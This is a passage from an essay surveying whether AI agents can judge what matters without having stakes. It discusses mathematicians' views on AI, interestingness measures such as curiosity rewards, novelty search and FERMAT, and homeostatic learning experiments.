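To some outsiders this looks like an excuse, because mathematicians rewarded proofs for generations and began to play them down just as machines became good at producing them. Braverman replies that moving the goalposts is part of a mathematician's job. If someone invented alchemy and the price of gold collapsed, nobody would blame the appraisers.

The analogy works well for the credit that a new proof earns, which has depended partly on how rare such proofs were. But alchemy would change what people pay for gold without changing its uses, such as conducting electricity. A theorem might likewise have some importance that doesn't depend on anyone's appraisal.

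Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, wants novel "motivated explanations" to earn the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have earned. Proofs used to be a sign of human understanding, but machines can now produce them without it. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, warns against rewarding whatever AI systems still do badly, because they improve much faster than universities adapt. Braverman also rejects that approach. He treats people as the reference point, so a machine that wrote excellent explanations would not prove him wrong.

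### What a machine could take over

Braverman writes that "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*", a point about authority, not ability. He expects AI to help people explore and evaluate mathematics. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) also expect people to keep formulating and prioritising questions, but concede that AI may eventually do this better. They argue that mathematics would still need people because its purpose is to expand human knowledge and understanding.

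Others disagree about how long people will keep their advantage in taste. On a July 2026 panel recorded in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), the mathematician Steven Strogatz called that advantage short-term. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, doubted that anyone could mechanise a sense of beauty. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, expects AI to become "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians now do.

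Braverman's claim about authority stands even if Strogatz and Tsimerman are right, because it implies so little about performance. It gives no reason to expect a machine to judge a strange film or a new theorem worse than a person would. Braverman does add a claim about ability, that a community is a credible reference point only if plenty of its members actively do mathematics. People who stopped doing it might keep the right to say what matters but lose the competence to judge it.

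### Guidance that people can keep giving

If people decide what matters, they can keep adding to the guidance in old texts. When something new turns up, they can look at it and decide whether it matters, and their decision becomes a precedent. In the fourth week, the agent in the battery laboratory could keep the ruined cell and send pictures of the film to a biologist. If the biologist replied "don't throw that away", the agent would have guidance that no earlier text contains. Borrowed relevance would then run out only if the agent couldn't reach anyone, or if nobody could answer.

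The biologist may have no good answer, because she lacks precedent too. On Braverman's view, the biologist and the chemist have yet to decide how important the film is, and are not missing some fact about its importance. But people talk as if they can get such things wrong. Alex Kontorovich, another mathematician on the panel, described dismissing results as uninteresting and realising, after learning more, that they were breakthroughs. Braverman's view can allow for this if it relies on the judgment people would stand by once they understood the case, rather than on their first reaction.

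It is also unclear whose judgment counts. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, sees no consensus among mathematicians about what they value or why. András Juhász, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), wants to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whoever or whatever makes the discoveries. Braverman would let each camp make its case, then let the community combine the answers. In the case of the film, though, chemists and biologists belong to different communities, and the agent works for a company that wants a battery.

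People may also fail to follow the machine's work. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, discuss the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about seventeen million lines of code long. The check gave mathematicians good grounds for accepting the theorem, but they still had to work out which of the proof's ideas mattered. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers fears a mathematics with no community of human experts behind it.

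Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) is more hopeful, because people have always coped with complexity by abstraction. Undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics, which took brilliant people generations to develop, and AI could compress its own findings in the same way. But whoever compresses a proof has to choose what to leave out. If an AI writes the summary, people decide what matters from material the AI has already filtered by importance.

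The agent's speed makes this worse. It gets through 100 cells a day, or 3,000 a month. A biologist who spent an hour on each would need well over a year of working days, so the agent has to choose which ones to show her. If it classifies the film as contamination, she never hears of it. Continuing guidance therefore helps only if the agent can recognise when to ask, which is itself a judgment of relevance. The agent could keep every odd cell for later, since storage is cheap, but some choices in a long task can't be postponed.

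People can also take decades to find out whether they judged well. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory or relativity. Cryptography now relies on number theory, and satellite navigation relies on relativity. Windows on Theory concludes that even if artificial scholars could replace human ones with no loss of value, nobody could verify this soon.

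### Forecasting what people would value

An agent would need to ask less often if it could predict the answers. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tested how well a simple formula predicts which theorems mathematicians single out. The theorems came from Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics whose contributors mark some theorems as the main results of a file, put some on lists of notable theorems and refer to some by name. The formula is a weighted sum of features such as the length of a theorem's proof and the depth of the chain of earlier results behind it. Given one theorem that people had singled out and another from the same subfield that they had not, the formula ranked the first higher 78 to 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

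A single set of weights did almost as well as weights fitted separately to each of the three kinds of selection. For main results, it ranked 75.8 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 78.3 percent for the weights that fit main results best. It achieved 91 percent of their improvement over guessing, calculated as (75.8 − 50) / (78.3 − 50). The corresponding figures were 99 percent for lists and 98 percent for names.

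The formula could also predict later choices. Gangloff fitted it to the lists as they stood at several past dates and had it rank the theorems that were not yet on them. The theorems that curators added up to two and a half years later typically ranked above 87 to 89 percent of the others. Most of these additions were already standard material, so predicting them was easier than predicting how people will judge something new. But the formula was poor at picking which of several close variants people had preferred. Without clues that partly reflect hindsight, it was right 33 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for guessing.

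Even a perfect formula of this kind would only predict people's judgments. Voters decide an election even when a pollster predicts the result correctly, and if they surprise her, the mistake is hers. Likewise, if mathematicians study a theorem and find it dull, a high score from the formula does not oblige them to change their minds.

A forecast can take the place of a decision. If the agent predicts that biologists would ignore the film and throws the cell away, the biologists lose the chance to disagree. A forecast can also cause what it predicts, because people who read only what a system recommends will pick their favourites from its recommendations.

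The line is hardest to draw when a system predicts what people would value on reflection. If every chemist and biologist who studied the film for a year would come to think it important, a system could correctly predict that judgment before they reached it. But if their conclusions would depend on which arguments they heard first, there is no single answer to predict, and a system that acts on one has made the choice for them. A novel standard of importance may well be like this. Akshay Venkatesh, also on the panel, expects the use of machines to very rapidly change mathematicians' notions of what is interesting, so such a system would be trying to predict judgments that its own work helps to change.

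### Whether some significance is objective

Some results seem important whatever anyone thinks of them, because they lead to others. Kontorovich denies that theorems have intrinsic value, but his examples show why people think they do. Fermat's last theorem had no consequences that anyone cared about, yet attempts to prove it led to new theories of numbers. In 2026 an AI system refuted a conjecture about distances between points, and about a week later people used its ideas to settle an unrelated problem, which they could not have done just by deciding that the ideas mattered.

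Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, list three possible sources of a theorem's rank: its place in the structure of everything provable, its place in the part that people have explored, and reasons peculiar to human beings. For the first, they propose a measure called efficiency,

E = m / l

where l is the length of the theorem's statement and m is the total length of all the statements in its simplest proof. If a theorem takes 20 symbols to state and at least 20,000 to prove, its efficiency is 1,000, and anyone who quotes it saves a great deal of work. If the proof takes only 40 symbols, its efficiency is 2.

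Gangloff's results partly support this. In Mathlib and two other libraries, people favoured theorems whose proofs were long compared with their statements. But in Mathlib, ranking pairs by that ratio alone was correct only 67 to 69 percent of the time. Counting how many later results in the library used a theorem added almost nothing to the predictions. For definitions, later use predicted people's preferences better than features visible from the start did, at 68 percent against 61. Mathematicians seem to value definitions, but not theorems, largely for what they make possible. Gangloff cautions that agreement within one culture may reflect only what its members have learned to value together.

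Braverman can grant that whether a theorem unlocks other results is a matter of fact, because that doesn't settle which results are worth unlocking. Barkeshli and colleagues give an example of how easy it is to generate consequences. Joining ten true statements in pairs with "and", then repeating the process on the results, produces about 100 million true statements after three rounds, and nobody wants to read them. A theorem that opens the way to many others is important only if somebody cares about some of them, or about what they lead to. Once people have said what they care about, a machine may be better than they are at detecting what serves it.

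Hadari and Koberda propose an experiment that could challenge even this. Researchers would build perhaps a thousand isolated communities of AI agents, with different vocabularies, methods and values, and see which concepts recur. If communities with very different values all arrived at group theory, its importance would depend little on human taste. But the recurrence might only reflect shared training data, and researchers might not recognise a concept they know in an unfamiliar form.

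### Where the four views part

The table sets out what each view implies about a system with nothing at stake.

| View | Novel instance | Novel domain | Novel standard of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a being with stakes can judge | No firm prediction, because people have already framed the problem | Succeeds if rules or a score define the problem, fails if it needs reframing | Fails, and does not notice that the standard is in doubt |
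| New cases are made of familiar parts | Succeeds, given practice at combining | Succeeds where known laws still cover the parts | Can propose a standard, but not settle how much weight it deserves |
| A goal and feedback can replace examples | Succeeds | Succeeds after enough cheap, reliable trials, with blind spots | Gets no help, because nothing counts as winning |
| People decide what matters | Can succeed by applying people's standards | Can succeed once people have said what they want | Can forecast or propose, but has nothing to detect until people decide |

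The views differ most over the film. A designer who trusts feedback might give the agent a score for novelty, so that it looks again at whatever it can't yet predict. If such a score reliably picked out discoveries that people came to value, an agent could notice them without stakes. Defenders of the stakes view would expect the score to reward trivial oddities just as readily. Braverman could accept the score as a way to find candidates, but people would still have to choose among them.

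Stakes might improve judgment even if a novelty score also works. Suppose engineers build two systems that are identical except that one suffers lasting damage from its own mistakes. On the stakes view, that system should cope better when conditions change. The other views give no reason to expect a difference, provided both systems get the same information about their mistakes.

The views also differ on taste. On the familiar-parts view, a system can learn taste from the record of what people have valued. On the feedback view, it can learn taste from results. Defenders of stakes expect taste learned from the record to fail in cases the record doesn't cover. Braverman's view is compatible with either outcome, since even a system with excellent taste would only be forecasting what people will decide matters.

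Finally, agents sometimes lose track of their priorities during long tasks. Defenders of the stakes view can say that the priorities never mattered to the agent. On the other views, the cause may be more ordinary: the agent couldn't keep so many familiar steps together, its training never included such long runs, or people stopped guiding it. Better notes, longer practice or more frequent contact with a person should largely solve the problem if one of these causes is right, but they shouldn't be enough if the agent drifts because nothing matters to it.

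## Can curiosity or a measure of novelty stand in for stakes?

The novelty score that a designer might give the electrolyte agent is an interestingness measure, a computable score meant to pick out which novelties deserve a system's attention. People often look into things that bring them no obvious benefit, and sometimes they find something valuable. Designers use interestingness measures to try to get the same effect by calculation, but they may build their own sense of relevance into the measures.

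### Rewarding surprise

The simplest measure is the size of an agent's mistakes. The agent predicts what it will observe after each action, and the worse the prediction, the larger the reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the reward

r = −log p(φ(x′) | x, a)

Here x is the image now on the screen, a is the action, x′ is the next image, and φ reduces an image to a list of features. The reward is zero if the agent gave the outcome a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls.

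Burda and colleagues ran agents with this reward in 54 video games and simulations. The agents learned without seeing the score or any signal that a game had ended. One version still outscored random play in 75 percent of the 48 Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both sides of a game of Pong, they kept the ball in play so long that the software malfunctioned.

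The agents also tended to avoid dying, and an observer might have thought they had something to lose, although death was "just another transition" to them. Losing a life sent them back to the beginning, which experienced agents could predict well, so dying meant less reward.

People had contributed a good deal to these results. Game designers put new sights and challenges along the route to success, and Burda and colleagues suggest that this is why searching for surprises so often raised the score. In a few games, though, the curious agent did worse than random play. The researchers also chose φ. Agents that predicted raw pixels did badly everywhere, probably because small irrelevant details dominated their errors. Deepak Pathak and others had introduced a better φ in 2017 by training a network to work out which action led from one image to the next. Such features favour things the agent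 can control, and may leave out something important that it can't.

### The noisy television

Rewarding an agent for surprise has a well-known flaw. The agent can never learn to predict the static on an untuned television, so it can keep earning reward indefinitely by watching it.

Suppose an agent can watch one of three screens, each showing one colour per round. The first is always black, and the agent knows this. The second picks one of eight colours at random. The third repeats a fixed sequence of the same eight colours, which the agent gradually learns. If the agent considers all eight equally likely, its error is −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. On the third screen, it gives the right colour a probability of 1/8 in the first round, then 1/4, then 1/2, and 1 from then on.

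| Screen | Error in rounds 1 to 5 (bits) | Total error over 100 rounds | Total fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always black | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random colours | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 300 | 0 |
| Repeating sequence | 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 6 | 3 |

An agent rewarded for its prediction errors gets 50 times as much reward from the random colours as from the sequence, so it keeps watching the random colours. An agent rewarded for the fall in its errors (learning progress) gets no reward from the random colours. It watches the sequence until it has learned it, and then gets no more reward from it.

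Burda and colleagues built a version of this test in which an agent had to cross a maze of nine rooms and got an ordinary reward only at the end. The agent never found the goal without curiosity, but it usually learned to reach it every time when given a reward for surprise. When the researchers added a television to the maze and an action that switched it to a random channel, learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. The electrolyte agent's laboratory would have similar sources of random novelty, such as a loose wire that makes a voltmeter jump.

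### Rewarding what an agent learns

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of artificial curiosity, rewarded prediction error in 1990 and switched to rewarding improvement in 1991. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, expresses the idea in terms of data compression:

r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

Here h is everything the agent has observed, p_old and p_new are the agent's programs for reproducing h before and after it learned something, and C is the length of a program in bits. An observation is interesting for as long as it helps the agent find a shorter description of its history. Schmidhuber calls an unusually large saving a discovery. Newton's law of gravity, for example, takes only a few symbols to write but shortens the record of many falling objects.

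Counting the program's length matters because an agent could memorize 100 rounds of random colours and reduce its error on them to zero. But its program would have to store all 300 bits, so the total would be no shorter.

Trivial patterns that the agent can learn are harder to exclude. Suppose the laboratory refrigerator hums in a regular cycle. The agent can learn the cycle and earn a reward for it, though nobody cares about the hum. Schmidhuber could reply that gravity saves far more bits than the hum does, but the saving depends on what the laboratory records. Whoever installs the instruments therefore helps to determine what the agent finds interesting. If a microphone samples the hum thousands of times a second and a camera photographs the film once a day, the hum may well save more.

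Another difficulty is that an agent can measure its progress only after it has done the learning, whereas it has to choose what to study beforehand. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask whether past progress predicts future progress. They imagine an agent that tries ever more complex explanations of some data. If the last breakthrough came at a complexity of m bits, and the agent has since reached t bits without another, the chance of a further one is roughly

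2^−(t − m)

Ignoring smaller corrections, a gap of 10 bits makes the chance of a further breakthrough about 1 in 1,000. The size of earlier breakthroughs hardly matters. All else being equal, the agent should continue with whatever produced a breakthrough most recently. Experiments with three kinds of very simple computer confirmed the trend. But the result depends on what sort of data the world tends to produce. If data that take long to compute are rare enough, the chance is close to zero from the start. The rule is also of little use for the film, because the agent has only just seen it and has no record of progress to extend.

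Learning progress is also hard to estimate in practice. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) discusses WorldLLM, a system in which a language model writes hypotheses about how its environment responds and revises them as it acts. WorldLLM did best with a reward for plain prediction error and worse with a reward for learning progress, because its estimates of progress were poor.

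### Searching for what is different

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed a measure that needs no predictions. In novelty search, a program generates many candidates, such as controllers for a robot, and keeps the ones that behave least like their predecessors. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, score a behaviour x by its average distance from the k most similar behaviours so far:

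ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are those k behaviours. A high score means that the search has found little else like x.

Lehman and Stanley tested this with simulated robots in a maze whose dead ends lead close to the goal. A search that favoured robots for finishing near the goal got stuck in the dead ends and solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs. Picking robots at random solved it in 4, and novelty search, which ignored the goal when scoring robots, solved it in 39. They compare such problems to a Chinese finger trap, in which you have to push your fingers together before you can pull them free. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, they conclude more generally that the more ambitious an objective is, the less it helps a search to measure progress towards it.

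This is good evidence that a search can find something valuable without aiming at it. But Lehman and Stanley had decided which differences counted. They described each robot's behaviour by the place where it stopped, and reaching a certain place was the whole task. The outer walls of the maze also limited the number of new places. With two walls removed, a robot could always do something new by wandering off in a slightly different direction, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. (The search that favoured finishing near the goal solved it in 2.)

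Novelty search did not need a very precise description of behaviour. It did about as well when the researchers recorded 200 points along each robot's path. It still worked when they recorded only which of 16 squares the robot stopped in, though it needed about three times as many trials. It did much worse, succeeding in 11 of 40 runs, when they recorded only the distance from the goal, because robots in different parts of the maze then looked alike.

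Suppose the agent describes each ruined cell by its remaining capacity, as a percentage. The film's cell has 2 percent left, and the three most similar cells have 2, 3 and 1. With k = 3, its novelty is (0 + 1 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67, which is unremarkable. Now suppose the description also includes how similar the fragments in a cell are to one another, on a scale from 0 to 100. The film scores 95 and the other three cells score about 5, so its novelty rises to about 90. The film therefore stands out only if somebody thought of comparing fragments, or if the agent can think of it.

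### Asking a language model what is interesting

Lehman and Stanley later helped develop OMNI, which relies on human judgment more openly. *OMNI* (2023) starts from the problem that an agent can learn countless tasks that aren't worth learning. A robot that can stack two red blocks could go on to stack two blue ones, then two green ones, and make progress each time. OMNI therefore uses a language model to pick out which learnable tasks are interesting, on the grounds that the model has absorbed human notions of interestingness from human text.

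*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends this to tasks that nobody has listed. A language model invents a task and writes the code for it. The system finds the most similar tasks in its archive, and the model then judges whether the new one is interesting compared with them, for instance because it is surprising or worthwhile. This imitates how a researcher has an idea and then checks the literature.

Here the borrowing is complete, because the judgment itself comes from humans. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that the approach works in practice but question how far it can go. It amounts to asking what a human would want to learn next, and a machine with different knowledge might benefit from something else. They also doubt that a language model can tell promising directions from unpromising ones in domains where humans haven't developed intuitions, which is the central worry about borrowed relevance.

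Gangloff had a 2024 language model rate theorems and definitions in the Mathlib library. Given only the statements, it ranked a theorem that contributors had listed as a main result above an unlisted one 76 percent of the time. Combining its ratings with his formula raised this to 81 percent. For definitions, the model was right only 55 percent of the time, little better than guessing. Mathematicians value definitions largely for what they make possible, so some of the information that even a newer model would need does not exist yet. Gangloff suggests that an exploring system keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by its use.

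### Learned interestingness in mathematics

A system can also learn an interestingness measure from results. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) presents FERMAT, a program that starts with a few mathematical concepts and combines them into new definitions and conjectures. Most combinations are worthless, so the program needs a score to choose which ones to develop.

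Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model write such scores as short computer programs. They ran FERMAT with each score, kept the best ones and had the model improve on them, round after round. One variant, EvoAbstract, also saved useful pieces of code for reuse. They judged the scores by how many items FERMAT rediscovered from a list of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory number theory textbook. The table gives the average number rediscovered per one-minute run.

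| How FERMAT chose what to develop | Starting from zero and "the next number" | Starting from basic arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Hand-written novelty score | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Hand-written simplicity score | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| Evolved score | 10.2 | 22.4 |
| Evolved score with reusable code (EvoAbstract) | 9.6 | 24.0 |

FERMAT started from zero and the idea of a next number and reached addition, multiplication and divisibility. When it started from basic arithmetic, it reached prime numbers. Nobody wrote the score that guided it by hand, but it evolved to match a list that people had chosen, so the human standard entered through the reward. Even the best scores were skewed in odd ways. They weighted equality so heavily that FERMAT produced large numbers of redundant or empty statements.

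The novelty score did no better than chance from the first starting point and hardly any better from the second. Critics who say that novelty is easy to produce can cite this result, since almost every combination of concepts is new but almost none is worth having. Defenders can fairly object that the test would have given no credit to a measure that led FERMAT to excellent mathematics missing from the textbook. But their objection also shows how hard it is to prove that a measure finds worthwhile things no one specified, because someone has to recognise them as worthwhile.

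Newness seems to be part of what mathematicians look for. Gangloff's formula scored a theorem higher if it differed from earlier results but lower if its statement surprised a general language model, so a measure that rewarded surprise would have moved scores in the wrong direction. No single feature did as well as the whole formula. Proof length, for example, can mislead, because a routine calculation can have a very long proof, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) lists eleven reasons for finding a mathematics problem interesting, and only three concern newness or surprise. The others include elegance, connections to other areas and the chance to build intuition by playing with examples.

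### What people still supply

Amayuelas, Schmidhuber and colleagues argue that most language-model agents aren't curious. Such an agent can try many things and read the results, but it doesn't choose actions for what it will learn from them. In their example, which could describe the electrolyte agent, one system generates various hypotheses about a new material and tests them in arbitrary order. A curious system keeps several rival hypotheses, predicts what each experiment would show under each one, and runs the experiment that would best tell them apart. It then revises its hypotheses and remembers the revision.

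For open-ended curiosity, they also require that the system choose what to investigate. No current system meets all of their conditions. WorldLLM draws its hypotheses from an environment that people specify. SENSEI learns a model of its surroundings by seeking out what it is uncertain about, but what counts as interesting is fixed before it starts exploring. AutoDiscovery comes closest. Its language model rates how likely a hypothesis is to be true before and after a test on real data, and the search favours hypotheses whose ratings change. It has no assigned research question, but people still provide the datasets.

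It would be unreasonable to demand a measure with no human contribution, since somebody has to build the system and even an infant starts with senses and preferences it didn't choose. The important question is whether a general ingredient can lead to specific judgments that its designers couldn't have made. Lehman and Stanley described a robot's behavior very generally, by where it stopped, and this led to routes they had not programmed. The reward for surprise was the same in all 54 of Burda's environments. Such measures borrow much less from humans than copied verdicts do, and they can reach cases that nobody has described. But the less a measure borrows, the more its results seem to depend on the surroundings, such as the walls of a maze or a well-designed game. The laboratory doesn't provide similar constraints, because one ruined cell can differ from another in practically endless ways.

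### Whether human curiosity is different in kind

Human curiosity looks similar in outline. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed in 1960 that novelty, surprise, complexity and incongruity create an uncomfortable uncertainty, which people try to reduce. When they have too little of it, they look for more. Schmidhuber thinks that learning progress explains the curiosity of infants, mathematicians and comedians alike. He recalls learning to juggle three balls and seeing himself grin in the mirror whenever he improved. Anecdotes like this don't show that people are curious only about what they can learn to predict, and Schmidhuber proposed experiments to test whether pleasure peaks when predictions improve fastest.

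Defenders of the stakes view can point out that people give something up to pursue their curiosity. A chemist who spends a year on a worthless film has lost the year. An agent rewarded for surprise that watches static all month is doing extremely well by its only standard. It has no way to detect that something has gone wrong, so engineers have to notice the problem and change the reward. Schmidhuber's framework leaves out such losses, and he says explicitly that he is ignoring the possibility that curiosity may "kill the cat".

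Having something to lose would give the agent a reason to stop watching the television, as hunger eventually does for a person. Other goals can have the same effect, as they probably did for the agents in Burda's maze that left the television and collected the reward at the end. A person does have something to lose by watching and the agent doesn't, but a reason to stop wouldn't help the agent choose what to study next, just as a mathematician's stakes don't help her judge which theorem matters.

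A more important difference may be that people revise what they are curious about. A chemist who has always compared cells by their capacity can start comparing the fragments instead, because the film reminds her of something she once read about heredity. In novelty search, the distance measure stays as the designer wrote it. A program could revise its own measure, as EvoAbstract's evolving scores show, but it needs a standard for deciding which revision is better. EvoAbstract's standard was a textbook, while people get theirs from a mixture of needs, upbringing and argument, and often can't state it.

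Even an ideal curiosity score would not measure importance. Suppose the agent studies the film, learns exactly how each piece passes on its pattern of defects, and can soon predict every new fragment. Its learning progress then falls to zero, just as it would if the film had turned out to be dirt with a simple structure, and an agent following the score moves on. But a biologist who had just understood how the film copies itself would probably be more excited than ever.

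## Does having something to lose improve judgment in changed conditions?

On the stakes view, an agent that could be harmed by its own mistakes should cope better with changed conditions than one that is merely curious. Engineers have built a few systems relevant to this idea, and neurologists and biologists have studied people and animals that have a great deal to lose and still choose badly.

### A network whose answers affect its own learning

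The most direct test on a machine is the experiment by Man and colleagues, who kept swapping the labels of handwritten digits while a network was learning to read them. The digits can change the network's learning rate, a number that sets how strongly each example alters the weights. At a low rate, the network learns slowly but keeps what it has learned, while at a high rate it picks up new labels quickly and forgets old ones just as quickly. Man and colleagues compare the digits to cups of coffee and beer, which a drinker has to tell apart to stay alert.

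The rate starts at 0.005. The network trains on every image, and at regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the program also does the following:

1. The network classifies the current image.
2. If its answer is 5 or more, the program proposes raising the rate by 0.0005. If the answer is 4 or less, it proposes lowering the rate by the same amount.
3. One copy of the network trains on the last 100 images at the proposed rate, and another copy trains on them at the current rate.
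4. The program compares how accurately the two copies classify those images.
5. If the proposed rate gives higher accuracy, the network adopts it. Otherwise the rate stays the same.

When the labels never changed, a network with a constant rate did best and the self-regulating network did slightly worse. The gap stayed small up to about 10 label swaps per epoch (one pass through the training images). At 500 swaps per epoch, or one every 100 images, the constant-rate network fell nearly to chance, 10 percent for ten digits, while the self-regulating network kept improving. Results were similar with pictures of clothing. When stable periods alternated with periods of frequent swaps, the self-regulating network raised its rate during the frequent swaps but was slow to lower it afterwards, which may have hurt its accuracy in later stable periods.

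Man and colleagues credit the network's "skin in the game". They argue that a network that misreads a digit will also mispredict what the digit does to it, so it has an incentive to read well. But in their published algorithm, the digit determines only whether the program proposes a higher or a lower rate. About half of all digits are 5 or more, so the direction is close to random. If the network mistakes a 0 for a 9, the program proposes a higher rate instead of a lower one. As usual, it adopts the new rate only if accuracy on recent images improves. The misreading carries no direct penalty, so it is hard to see what the network has to lose by it.

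The accuracy check could explain the whole result. Frequent label swaps make a high learning rate useful, the check detects this, and the rate rises. Neither comparison network had such a check. One kept its rate constant, and the other's drifted at random. Man and colleagues also did not compare their network with Adam, a standard method for adjusting the size of learning steps, arguing that such methods rely on past adjustments that go out of date when labels change.

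The experiment lacks an obvious control, a network that proposes each change by coin toss but is otherwise identical. If it does just as well, the digits' effect on the self-regulating network adds nothing. A simpler control would fix the rate at the level where the self-regulating network's rate settled. A proper test of stakes would also need real damage. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), a paper on simulated agents that help each other, defines vulnerability as a loop in which an agent that is falling apart finds it harder to look after itself. Engineers could, for example, permanently disable a few units in one of two otherwise identical networks whenever it misreads a digit. If that network adapted better despite the damage, that would be strong evidence for the stakes view.

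Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, come closest to such a comparison. Their simulated agents have a store of health that can only decline. In each encounter, a partner makes a request, either politely or in a businesslike way, and the agent can answer or refuse. It can also seek protection by appealing for sympathy or, if it answers, by offering an exchange. Some agents met partners who rewarded appeals after polite requests and exchanges after businesslike ones, others met partners with the opposite habits, and both groups learned what worked.

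Chen and Chen then continued the lives of 400 experienced agents in three ways. In one version, damage built up until the agent died. In another, the agent got its health back after every encounter, and in the third it suffered no damage. Agents in the two versions without lasting damage had a score to maximise instead. Only the effects on the agent's own future disappeared in these versions. The agents still used what they had learned about their partners, and in all three versions the right kind of answer raised the chance of protection by about 30 percentage points.

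The agents' design almost guaranteed this result, because they predict a partner's reaction from a weighted tally of earlier reactions and consider health only when comparing their options. They had also done their early learning under threat of death, and their partners' habits did not change afterwards. In another of Chen and Chen's tests, mortal agents did face a change when they met a partner who reversed the usual habits. Those that could learn from this partner's reactions gradually adjusted over 20 encounters and lived about three rounds longer than those that could not. The agents without that information hardly adjusted, though they had just as much to lose.

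### Robots that recovered from inverted vision

*Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (Di Paolo, 2000) describes simulated robots that coped with a more drastic change. They had evolved to steer towards lights while keeping the activity of each artificial neuron within limits. Whenever a neuron went outside its limits, its connections began to change. Di Paolo then swapped left and right in the robots' vision. At first they could no longer find the lights, and in most cases this pushed neurons outside their limits, so their connections began to change. After a long period of failure, the robots steered towards lights again. They also recovered from large changes to the strength of their sensors and motors.

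This is weaker evidence for the stakes view than it looks, because nothing bad happens to a robot whose neurons go out of bounds. Man and colleagues criticise earlier work of this kind because its designers attached the word "homeostatic" to arbitrary values without making the system vulnerable. If they are right, Di Paolo's robots recovered without having anything to lose. Their connections kept changing while their neurons were out of bounds, and evolution had presumably favoured robots whose neurons returned to bounds once the robots were steering properly. *Multi-Scale Temporal Homeostasis Enables Efficient and Robust Neural Networks* (Hakim, 2026) likewise reports better recovery from disturbances in networks that merely keep their own activity in range.

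Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, returned to these models and discussed whether habits might have their own self-sustaining identity. A defender could then say that the robots had something to lose, their habit of steering towards lights. But a habit is a much weaker stake than a life, and engineers can build systems that restore their habits without giving them a metabolism.

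### Rewards based on need

Homeostatic reinforcement learning gives agents needs in a more explicit way. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define an agent's drive as the distance between its internal state and an ideal state, and its reward as the amount by which an event reduces that drive:

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + … + |h_N* − h_N|ⁿ)^(1/m)

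r = D(H before) − D(H after)

Here h₁ to h_N are quantities such as temperature and blood sugar, the starred values are their ideal levels, and n and m are constants. Suppose water is the only need, n is 4 and m is 2, so that the drive is the square of the shortage. An animal that is 40 units short has a drive of 1,600. A drink of 20 units reduces the drive to 400, and the reward is the reduction, 1,200. A second drink has a reward of only 400, and a third takes the animal past its ideal level, so its reward is −400. The same amount of water matters more or less depending on the animal's condition, which is a simple form of relevance.

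Such an agent can also avoid some dangers it has never met. Keramati and Gutkin started 100,000 simulated agents 30 units from the ideal state and let them move one unit at a time. The agents moved at random at first, but every step away from the ideal was slightly punishing, so they turned back before reaching any extreme. None strayed further than 61 units in 1,500 steps. This works when things get steadily worse on the way to the danger, but not when the danger comes without warning, as with a sweet-tasting poison.

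An animal has to estimate from taste and smell what a food will do for it. Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking reward and keeping the body stable are equivalent for an agent that prefers earlier rewards to later ones, but only if its estimates are right on average. Saccharin tastes nourishing but contains no calories, so an animal that works to get it is acting on a need of its own while being wrong about what meets that need.

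In mathematical form, a need looks much like a supplied goal. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) treats a need as one of several objectives for general learning methods. Man and colleagues argue, however, that a vulnerable system isn't maximising an arbitrary reward, because its object is "simply to keep playing the game". That difference may be important in deciding whose goal it is, but it gives no reason to expect better judgment.

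Later work has not yet shown that having something to lose improves judgment in changed conditions. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review the field and suggest that it may lead to robust artificial learning. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that an agent that can be injured or die has to learn how its world works in general, because tricks that suit one task won't keep it alive for long. They propose a framework for testing this but report no new experiment. *OpenLife* (2026) describes language-model agents that have to sustain themselves. When their first approach failed, they switched from writing a lot to writing what only they could produce. These are selected episodes, though, and agents with nothing at stake might have done the same.

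### Patients who reason well and choose badly

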